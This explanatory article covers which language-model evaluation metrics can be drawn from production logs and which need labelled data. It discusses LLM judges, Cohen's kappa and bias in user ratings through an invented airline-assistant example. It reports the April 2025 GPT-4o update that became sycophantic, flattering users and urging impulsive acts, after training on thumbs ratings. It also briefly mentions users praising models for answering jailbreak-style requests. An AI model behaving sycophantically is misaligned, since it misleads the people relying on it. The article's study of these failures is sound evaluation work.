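# Language model evaluation metrics: which can come from production logs and which need labelled data

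## What a production log records and what a label adds

A language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to text. An evaluation metric is a number that summarises some quality of the model's behaviour, such as how often its answers are polite or correct. Organisations now use language models as support assistants, coding tools and search aids, and ordinary use produces a large store of records called the production log. The log contains users' messages, the model's answers, its requests to other software (tool calls), the results of those calls, and any reactions users left.

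Verified judgements of answer quality are much scarcer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of good ground-truth data among the barriers to checking AI systems after release, because true answers often arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. The paper draws on a literature review and on workshops that the US standards institute NIST held with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. So it matters which metrics an organisation can compute from the log alone and which require someone to judge the answers first.

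### One exchange, field by field

In an invented example, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's support assistant to move a Friday flight to Saturday. The airline's rules forbid changes to such tickets, but the assistant agrees, politely and clearly, and then calls the booking tool. The rule is realistic, since American Airlines' *Basic Economy* describes these fares as non-changeable and non-refundable unless the fare rules state otherwise.

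Engineers call the full record of an exchange like this a trace. The practitioners' site hamel.dev defines it as every message, tool call and data retrieval from the user's first query to the final response. The table below shows what the airline's trace might contain. Most of its fields follow OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a shared list of names for the data software can record about an AI system. The last field is the customer's rating. LangChain, which makes tools for building and testing such systems, includes ratings in the metadata it stores with each run.

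| Field | What it holds in the airline example |
|---|---|
| Model and usage | The model's name and the amount of text it read and wrote |
| System instructions | The operator's standing orders: be courteous, use the booking tool, keep to the fare rules |
| Input message | A request to move Friday's flight to Saturday, with a booking reference |
| Retrieved documents | The identifier of one help page and a relevance score |
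| Tool definitions | A booking-change tool that takes a booking reference, a flight number and a date |
| Output message | A friendly reply saying that the ticket allows the change and that the assistant has made it |
| Tool call arguments | The three values, each in the right format |
| Tool call result | A confirmation |
| User feedback | A thumbs-up |

A reader can judge several qualities of the exchange from this record alone. The wording of the reply shows whether it is polite, and comparing it with the request before it shows whether it is coherent. Here, the customer asked for Saturday and got an answer about Saturday. A short program can check that the tool call was valid by comparing the three values with the tool's definition and looking for an error in the result. Microsoft offers a ready-made evaluator for this last check, Tool Call Success, which looks for technical failures.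 Its catalogue has separate entries for whether an agent followed its system instructions and whether it took an action its operator had explicitly disallowed. The airline assistant's call would pass the check for technical failures but fail the one for disallowed actions.

Whether the airline allowed the change depends on the ticket's fare class and the rule for that class. The record contains neither, because the assistant never looked up the booking and the log has the help page's identifier but not its text. Even a copy of the general rule might not be enough, since the rules of a particular fare override American's general rule.

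The reply also makes two factual claims. The first, that this ticket allows changes, is false, but nothing in the record shows that. The second is that the assistant has made the change. The confirmation message supports this claim but doesn't prove that the booking in the database changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between the transcript, which is everything that passed during the exchange, and the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

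It is harder still to judge whether the exchange was good for the customer. The thumbs-up suggests that the customer was happy, but if gate staff refuse the ticket on Saturday, the exchange was a bad one. Checking compliance with the policy doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reports that in a test about booking a flight, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that led to a better solution for the user, though it failed the test as written.

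### Labels, judges and the measures of their errors

A label is a verdict on one answer or action, made by a person or by checking a verified source, that its users treat as true. In the airline case, a fares specialist might open the booking, read the rule and write "not allowed". A program that compared the booking with the official fare table would also produce a label. Both labels add a fact from outside the log. Sometimes the log already contains all the facts needed, and the label adds only a trusted reader's verdict on them.

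Labels can be wrong, even though people treat them as true. Princeton HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 simulated airline support tasks in τ-bench have known faults in their grading or wording. For example, some answer keys cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. This is close to the invented assistant's mistake, but here the mistake is in the answer key. Anthropic suggests that a task is sound if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it.

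A reference answer is a verified correct answer that a scorer compares with the model's answer. For the Saturday request, it might explain that the ticket allows no changes and offer a price for a new one. A rubric is a written list of criteria, useful when many different answers would be acceptable. Anthropic gives a sample rubric for a refund conversation: the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on what the policy lookup returned.

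A judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output, with a rubric, a reference answer, both or neither. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the method, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result covers only which of two chat answers people preferred, and the judge is now several generations old. Anthropic describes today's judges as flexible and easy to scale, but inconsistent from run to run and in need of calibration against human graders.

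A reference-free metric is a score computed without a reference answer, such as a word count, a check that the output has the right format, or a judge's rating of the tone. For machine translation, Yan's *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* recommends three metrics that compare the output with a human translation (chrF, BLEURT and COMET) and one that doesn't need a human translation (COMETKiwi). A reference-free metric may still need labels. If it relies on a judge, someone has to label a sample and compare those labels with the judge's scores to find out whether the scores can be trusted.

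Suppose the fares specialist labels 200 logged answers to requests for ticket changes, marking each as a breach of the fare rules or not, and a judge scores the same 200. These are invented counts:

| | Specialist: breach | Specialist: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Judge does not flag it | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity, which Yan calls by its machine-learning name, recall, is the share of true cases that the judge flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge leaves unflagged (162 of 180, or 90%). Prevalence is the share of answers in which the behaviour occurs (20 of 200, or 10%). The judge flags 17% of the answers, so reporting its flags as the breach rate would overstate that rate by 70%, though one can correct the figure using sensitivity and specificity. Fewer than half of the flags,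 16 of 34, are real breaches.

Judge and specialist agree on 178 of the 200 answers, or 89%. That sounds respectable until one tries a judge that never flags anything. It agrees with the specialist on all 180 answers without a breach and so scores 90%, while it misses every breach there is. Cohen's kappa guards against this by taking out the agreement that chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

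The judge flags 17% of answers and the specialist 10%. If their flags were unrelated, they would both flag 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017 of answers and both pass 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.747, for a chance agreement of 0.764. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

Kappa depends on prevalence, so a value measured in one setting may not hold in another. If breaches fell from 10% of answers to 1% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, kappa would drop to about 0.12, and only about one flag in thirteen would mark an actual breach.

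### Three questions about any metric

Someone who asks whether a metric "can come from the logs" may be asking any of three things:

1. Does the log contain what decides the verdict?
2. Can the available judge read it correctly?
3. Do the logged cases represent all use?

A log's contents depend partly on settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the text of messages opt-in, so a log may record the model's name and the conversation's length but none of the text. For retrieved documents, OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score, but a log with only these omits the passage given to the model. It also lets teams filter or truncate messages, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. In larger systems, the records may also be scattered, and Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to combine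 logs across distributed infrastructure. These gaps can make it impossible to judge an answer from the log, but an organisation can sometimes fix this by storing more. If the airline had stored the fare rules and the ticket's fare class with each exchange, the log would be enough to determine whether the change was allowed.

A judge would still have to find the fare class, match it to the right clause and notice any exception. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* lists the judges the company supplies and marks whether each one requires ground truth. The judges for correctness and tool-call correctness require it, while those for safety, relevance and groundedness (whether the documents given to the model support its answer) do not. This tells customers what data to give each judge. Measuring how often a judge is right still requires a comparison like the one with the 200 labelled answers, and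 the result can depend heavily on whether the judge sees a reference answer, as Zheng and colleagues found with mathematics questions.

Some use never reaches the production log, and even perfect labels on every logged chat would not make up for its absence. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues spoke of employees who use AI services on personal accounts and devices, where their employer can't see it. They also expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which would skew any sample built on ratings. At the airline, the assistant's log has no record of customers who telephone and no history for a fare that goes on sale next month.

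### The rule of thumb

A common rule of thumb is to measure tone, coherence and basic safety from production logs, and to keep curated labels for domain-specific metrics. LangChain's guidance is similar, listing safety checks, format checks and judges of clarity, coherence, helpfulness and tone among the evaluators that work on live traffic. Correctness, factual accuracy and exact matches with known labels need reference outputs, so they belong in tests on prepared datasets. The hamel.dev page *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* explains this split by noting that production data usually lacks reference outputs, so teams may rely more on judges that don't need them.

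This is practical advice, and some of it comes from LangChain and Databricks, which are documenting their own products. It is attractive partly because logs are plentiful, which is a reason for some caution. Participants in the NIST workshops named the streetlight effect as a hazard of monitoring. Rao and colleagues explain it as the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

The rule of thumb separates general behaviour from specialist quality, but LangChain, one of its sources, separates scores that need a reference answer from scores that don't. These two divisions can differ. A ban on changing basic economy tickets is specific to one domain, yet if the log held the fare class and the rule, a judge could check the assistant against them without a reference answer. Databricks sells a judge of this type, which tests responses against written guidelines and requires no ground truth. Helpfulness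 is a general quality, and LangChain includes it among those a judge can score on live traffic. In the airline's log, the reply about Saturday looks helpful and has a thumbs-up, but whether it helped the customer depends on what happens at the gate.

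## What a judge must see to score an answer correctly

Suppose two passengers, one with a basic economy ticket and one with a flexible ticket, send the airline's assistant the same request to move a Friday flight to Saturday. The assistant agrees to both in the same words, and the booking tool returns the same confirmation. The airline's rules allow the change only for the flexible ticket, so the first reply is wrong and the second is correct. A judge that reads only the log can't tell them apart, because the two entries differ only in the booking reference, which doesn't show the fare.

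### Why look-alike cases limit a judge

Suppose the log holds 100 such entries and 30 of them break the rules. A judge that never flags anything will be right 70 times, and no other strategy does better on average. Flagging some entries at random doesn't help. If the judge flags a share q of the entries, it will on average flag that same share of the breaches and of the permitted changes. Its sensitivity is then q and its specificity is 1 − q. The mean of the two is the balanced accuracy:

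(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5

The result is the same for every q, and a coin toss would score as well.

The general form of this argument is the data-processing inequality from information theory. If the judge's verdict V depends on the true verdict T only through X, the record the judge reads, then I(T; V) ≤ I(T; X), where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This means that nothing a judge does with a record can restore information that the record lacks. A larger model, a longer prompt or a vote among ten judges can't restore it either, because each only processes the same record.

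Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, turn this into a test of whether a judge's input is adequate. Two situations may look the same in the input only if every possible answer would deserve the same verdict in both. The airline's judge therefore needs the fare class but not the passenger's name or seat, which don't affect any verdict on the change. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets a similar condition for legal questions about AI agents. A log may show that an agent used delegated authority without showing whether that authority was still valid at the time. Janssen's report makes a conceptual argument and describes a planned experiment, but it has no experimental results.

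A judge can also use what it learned in training. It can mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true without seeing a document. The inequality still holds, but X now includes the judge's learned knowledge as well as the text it is given. The airline's judge may know from training that American sells fares that passengers can't change, but it can't know from training which fare this passenger bought.

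### The same judges with and without the source

One of Kumar and colleagues' examples comes from RAGTruth, a public collection of AI answers in which people marked the errors. A user asked the average cost of adding a storey to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. The reply looks properly cautious on its own, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

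Kumar and colleagues, of the company Hosho, made this kind of comparison on seven public datasets. They kept the model and the scoring fixed and changed only whether the judge saw the material that the answer had to respect. Their clearest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) scored a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Seeing the documents made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

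A judge that can't see the source can flag correct answers as well as miss errors. On sentences from news summaries, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences when it couldn't see the article, but also 80% of the correct ones, so nearly half of its flags were false. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences. An operator who relied on the scores produced without the article would greatly overestimate the error rate.

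Seeing the source didn't help the judge equally on every task. For summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't use so much text. For translations out of English in two language pairs, it made the judge worse by 7 to 11 points.

A judge can score an answer almost as well from the relevant passages as from the whole source. In a test on 166 answers, a judge that saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, kept 98% of the sensitivity it had with the full source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge saw the other 89% of the text instead, false alarms nearly tripled. The passages that bear on the answer are therefore the most important ones to keep in a production log. OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and relevance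 score, but these are enough only if the team can later fetch the same text.

The team wrote down 83 testable prediction clauses before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their numerical threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions drawn from theory failed, but the experiments confirmed the gap between judges that saw the source and judges that didn't. The team kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they were written.

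### When a system acts on a judge that lacks the facts

Some systems send a judge's criticisms back to the model and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions containing constraints that a program can check, such as limits on length or format. The responses met 84% of the constraints before revision, but only 70% after the model revised them using criticism from a judge that had seen only the response. Those revisions met 90 constraints that the original responses had failed and failed 331 that the originals had met. Telling the model to revise without giving it any criticism raised the share from 84% to 87%, and criticism from a judge that had seen the instruction raised it to 88%.

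That judge knew nothing about the task, which is rare in practice. In a more realistic follow-up on 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as would happen if an operator had put them in the system instructions. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. On a question-answering dataset, where the judge saw the question but not the source, accuracy fell by 3.7 points. A bare instruction to revise lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the same dataset, so this test gives little evidence that the judge's criticisms themselves did harm.

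### Questions the judge can answer itself

In the house example, the judge needed a document. Other questions need only expertise, which a judge may have. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), using 160 finance questions written by financial professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered the questions, and experts judged whether each of the 1,200 responses was correct. Five of the models then acted as judges.

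The judges agreed well with the experts mainly on questions they could answer correctly themselves. The table gives Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o when it had to pick the correct one of two responses:

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

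When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its agreement with expert graders (kappa) was 0.86 on questions it had got right and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. On the questions it had got wrong, agreement was lower than with no reference, presumably because its own answer led it to favour responses with the same mistake. Using an expert's answer instead raised kappa on these questions to 0.83. The experts had graded with the same reference, which may have increased their agreement with the judge.

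The correctness of the reference mattered most. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after experts had confirmed them. The average fell to 0.46 without a reference and to 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. An expert can therefore check a model's answer instead of writing one from scratch, but the check is necessary because models make mistakes. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark, they found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15.

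These finance questions each have one correct answer. When many answers are acceptable, a reference can mislead the judge. In Kumar and colleagues' work on news summaries, adding a correct human summary to the article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge tended to flag true sentences, probably because the reference summary left them out. On questions with a single answer, the judge scored 0.919 with a reference alone and 0.852 with the source material.

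References don't always make judges less accurate on open-ended work. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references written by strong models improved the average accuracy of 11 open-source judges. Those judges were choosing the better of two answers, and seeing an example of a good answer may help more with that task than with finding unsupported sentences.

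### Will better judges make labels unnecessary?

The judges in *No Free Labels* are old models, and newer models can answer many more questions. If a judge is reliable on the questions it can answer, each new generation of judges should need fewer reference answers.

Newer results support this for problems that a model can solve by reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, which requires them to pick the correct answer from each pair. Without a reference answer, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 chose correctly 70.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, with extended reasoning, 94.7%. A strong model can also write the reference for an inexpensive one. When GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each question, 11 of 14 inexpensive judges scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. The judges needed no human labels to reach these verdicts, but measuring their accuracy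 required the benchmark's labels.

Stronger judges also agree more closely with experts on matters of opinion. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the weakest judge. But a judge can still make many errors at this level of agreement, and on whether the ideas were sound, Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

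A test on solar-cell research gives the opposite result. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions whose answers they could compute from 45,441 records of experimental devices. A typical question might ask for the median efficiency of a group of cells across many papers. Six systems built on one small model produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 judged them under three conditions:

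| What Opus 5.5 saw | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share it marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| The same, plus retrieved passages and database query logs | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Question, answer and computed answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |

The extra evidence in the second row barely helped, because eight passages at most can't establish a median over hundreds of papers. The second row also shows how a bad judge can look good to a team that checks only the overall rate. Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, almost exactly the true share, but only because it rejected about as many correct answers as it accepted wrong ones.

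A judge without the answer key can sometimes rank systems in roughly the right order, but not always. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), judges that didn't see the correct tool call gave all three models higher scores but kept their order broadly the same. In the solar-cell test, Opus without the key got most of the order right, but the smaller judge Qwen3-14B ranked the least accurate of the six systems first. That system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

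A judge's capability also affects how well it uses a label. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against whatever reference they received. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it tended to follow its own knowledge instead. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. An airline that changed a rule last week needs a judge like GPT-5, because the new rule may contradict what the judge learned in training.

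### Private facts and unrecorded rules

So the objection is right about missing knowledge and reasoning, which better models can increasingly supply. But however well a judge reasons, it can't determine facts that are neither in its input nor in anything it learned, such as whether a particular passenger bought a flexible ticket.

However, the judge may be able to look the fact up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that search documents, open files or query databases before giving a verdict. With access to the booking system, the airline's judge could find the fare class and compare it with the official rules. If it did this reliably, its verdict would count as a label. The lookup has to return the facts as they stood when the assistant acted. If the passenger upgraded on Thursday, a judge checking on Friday would see a flexible ticket and could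 wrongly approve a change that the assistant made on Wednesday.

The judge must also correctly interpret what it finds. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents that gather evidence. The best scores were 54.5% for spotting problems in tool use and 47.5% for spotting problems in the final report, and judges were especially poor at noticing claims that the evidence didn't support. These scores come from models that are several months old.

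Even a written rule may have little effect if it conflicts with the judge's training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of unsafe content. The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on one dataset, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They had evidently understood the new definitions but had trouble applying them. Judges made better use of added facts, such as the meaning of new slang, when they had little prior knowledge of the subject.

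Some rules exist only as habits or shared understandings. Suppose the airline's supervisors, by unwritten custom, always allow a free change after a death in the family. A judge with the full fare table would mark such a change as a breach. Han and colleagues met a milder version of this problem. By convention, a question about the best solar cell may or may not include cells that stack several light-absorbing layers, and their judge needed an explicit rule to decide.

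Experts may disagree about an unwritten rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. They agreed where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules didn't specify how to value the quality of reasoning, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the models graded the same way as the majority or close to it. Choosing the model that agrees best with the examiners would therefore favour the majority reading, whether or not the institution wanted it. A stronger model can apply either reading, but someone with authority over the exam has to choose between them.

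## What user ratings and reactions can measure

Users know some of the facts that a judge can't find in the log, such as whether the code ran or which Saturday a traveller meant. When users rate an answer or react to it, they add part of that knowledge to the production log without anyone paying for a label.

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. It is scarce, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The paper also cites older research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Implicit feedback is what users do next without meaning to rate anything, such as rephrasing the question, correcting the assistant, copying the answer or leaving. There is far more of it, but each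 reaction has several possible causes.

| Signal | Usual metric | What it measures most directly | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs | Approval among people who chose to rate | A change in who rates |
| Stars | Average number of stars | Strength of approval among the same people | Personal habits, since some people never give five |
| Rephrasing | Share of answers after which the user asks again in other words | The user didn't get what they wanted | A vague first request |
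| Correcting | Share of answers the user disputes | Disagreement between user and assistant | A mistake by the user |
| Copying | Share of answers the user copies | The user has some use for the text | Copying a bad answer to show a colleague |
| Leaving | Share of conversations that end after one answer | The user stopped | Success and giving up, which look the same |

### How an 80% success rate can look like 29%

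Suppose the airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations and the customer is satisfied in 80% of them. If 1% of satisfied customers click thumbs up and 10% of dissatisfied customers click thumbs down, the assistant gets 80 thumbs up (1% of 8,000) and 200 thumbs down (10% of 2,000), for an apparent quality of 29% (80/280).

Collecting more data doesn't help, because with 100,000 conversations the airline would have 800 thumbs up and 2,000 thumbs down, and 29% of ratings would still be positive. Dividing the thumbs down by all conversations gives a failure rate of 2%, a tenth of the true rate.

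The error depends on how much readier dissatisfied users are to click. If q is the true share of good conversations and k is the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to respond, then:

q / (1 − q) = k × (thumbs up / thumbs down)

The airline's dashboard shows 80 and 200. It doesn't show k, and very different assistants would produce the same two counts:

| k | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | True share of good conversations |
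|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 6% | 67% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 80% |

There are two known counts and three unknowns (the quality and the two response rates), so the counts alone can't determine the quality.

Many teams ignore the level of their ratings and watch the trend, which works while users' clicking habits stay the same. If the share of good conversations fell from 80% to 70%, apparent quality would fall from 29% to 19%. But the same drop would occur with no change in quality if a more prominent button led 17% of dissatisfied customers to click instead of 10%. The people who leave ratings can also change without a redesign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, points out that as models improve, complaints about basic failures may become rarer, so other kinds of conversation would make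 up more of the rated sample. Comparing two models' ratings is harder still when users choose their own model, because the two groups of users may differ.

### Correcting for who responds

Some of this bias arises because customers rate some topics more often than others. Suppose instead that 8,000 of the airline's conversations are about baggage and 2,000 are about refunds. The assistant handles 90% of baggage conversations well, but only 40% of refund conversations. Customers rate 1% of baggage conversations and 10% of refund conversations, but within each topic satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to rate. The airline gets 72 thumbs up out of 80 ratings on baggage and 80 out of 200 on refunds, so the raw average is 152/280, or 54%. If the airline weights each topic by its share of conversations instead of its share of ratings, it gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, which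 is the true share of conversations handled well.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) builds on this standard survey method. The paper's software groups conversations into topics by meaning, estimates each topic's quality from its ratings, and weights the topics by their true share of traffic. For topics with few ratings, it pulls the estimate towards the overall average.

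Topic reweighting assumes that, within a topic, whether a user rates an answer does not depend on whether the answer was good. This is often false, since a customer who didn't get a refund is probably more likely to rate than one who did. In the first airline example, where dissatisfied customers are ten times as likely to rate on every topic, reweighting would leave the estimate at 29% if quality were the same across topics. Morandi and Viswanathan's fuller model drops the assumption and estimates separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users in each topic. That brings back the three unknowns, so they add rough prior knowledge that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to.

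The test used simulated feedback because real logs don't include the true answer. It started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored AI responses from 1 to 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as good. By that standard, 62.5% of the responses kept for the test were good. The simulation then hid the scores and generated users who rated responses on some topics more often than others and, within a topic, were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied.

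The raw average of this feedback was 26%, which was 36 points too low. Topic reweighting alone raised the estimate only to 36%, 26 points too low. The four versions of the model that lacked prior knowledge of response rates had errors of 22 to 33 points. With that knowledge, the model estimated 55%, and its error stayed between 4 and 13 points when the team varied the strength of the bias.

That is a large improvement, but the model's 95% interval still ran from 38% to 72%, which covers both a poor assistant and a fairly good one. When the simulated users had no extra tendency to complain, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points for the raw average to 12.5, because the model assumed a bias that wasn't there. The topic software also discarded about half of the responses because their prompts didn't fit any topic well, so an operator who did the same would have an estimate for only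 about half of the traffic.

Getting the prior knowledge is a harder problem. The dashboard shows how many users clicked, but k depends on how many satisfied and dissatisfied users there were, which is what the operator is trying to find out. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of conversations are good and taking k to be the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up. For the airline that ratio is 200/80, or 2.5, which gives a quality of 50% in the equation. Any dashboard would give the same result, because the method starts by assuming 50%. They argue that this isn't circular, since their priors are loose enough to allow for a true quality anywhere between 30% and 70%. But the airline's true quality of 80% lies outside that range, and the counts can't show which value inside it is right.

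If the airline had someone judge 200 randomly chosen conversations, it could usually estimate the share of good ones to within about 6 points, without any assumption about clicking. It could then combine that estimate with its dashboard figures to calculate k, and use k to interpret the thumbs ratings until the next labelled sample, provided that customers' habits didn't change in between. Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend a small labelled set to check how much bias remains.

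### Reading reactions in the conversation

Implicit feedback avoids some of this selection, because users who would never click a rating button still rephrase and complain. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied implicit feedback in two public collections of logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a service that gave free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for something missing.

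Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in the conversations, and most of it was negative. Two annotators agreed well on whether a message was positive, negative or neither, with a kappa of 0.74. By contrast, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT use, reports a kappa of only 0.13 between people who judged the quality of interactions. The definitions and samples differed, so a team can't use either figure for its own metric.

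Finding feedback automatically was difficult. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. A dashboard that counted the flagged messages would therefore show about 59% as many feedback messages as there were. Current models would probably do better.

Even a correctly detected reaction can be misleading. In both WildChat and LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to get the model to ignore its safety rules. An operator who used praise as a measure of quality would count these failures as successes. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow the clearest and most demanding requests,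 so the same metric can mean different things for different groups of users.

Complaints are also ambiguous because a user who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" may be reacting to a bad chart or may have just thought of an improvement. Liu and colleagues tested how much models could learn from such messages. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes giving it the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewrites. Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. It lowered scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. One explanation they offer is that the models learned to guess at unstated wishes, which makes answers worse when the request already states everything.

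When a user disputes an answer, someone has to decide who is right. A correction that differs sharply from the model's answer may be valuable knowledge that the model lacks, or it may be a mistake, and the model can't tell which. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signal-or-noise dilemma. For example, a passenger who writes "no, my ticket does allow changes" may be right about the ticket or may have misread its terms.

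Wang and colleagues train the model directly only on feedback close to what it would have predicted. For the rest, they train a separate critic that suggests revisions. In their tests, which relied mainly on simulated users, this method beat the unmodified model on all four groups of tasks. Ordinary training on the same feedback often made models worse. With one standard method, phi-4's score fell from 46.5 to 32.6 on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. Wang and colleagues' method has to discard conversations in which the user simply left, because they contain no reaction to learn from.

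Mouse movements could provide some of the missing feedback when users don't leave ratings. Chang and colleagues paid crowd workers to question pairs of chatbots about unfamiliar topics, and recorded their mouse movements and, through their webcams, where they looked. A model given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further into them. Mouse data helped most with long answers, where readers have to scroll.

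The true gain may be smaller, because the team chose the most useful measurements using all of its data, including the part it later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. At either accuracy, the signal is too weak to judge a single answer, though it might be useful when averaged over many answers. Chang and colleagues also warn that companies might track users this way without consent.

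### When approval and quality diverge: GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, favouring answers that would please users over honest ones. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings may have made a ChatGPT update more sycophantic. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers,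 so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI thought that changes to the model's memory and to the freshness of its data may also have contributed.

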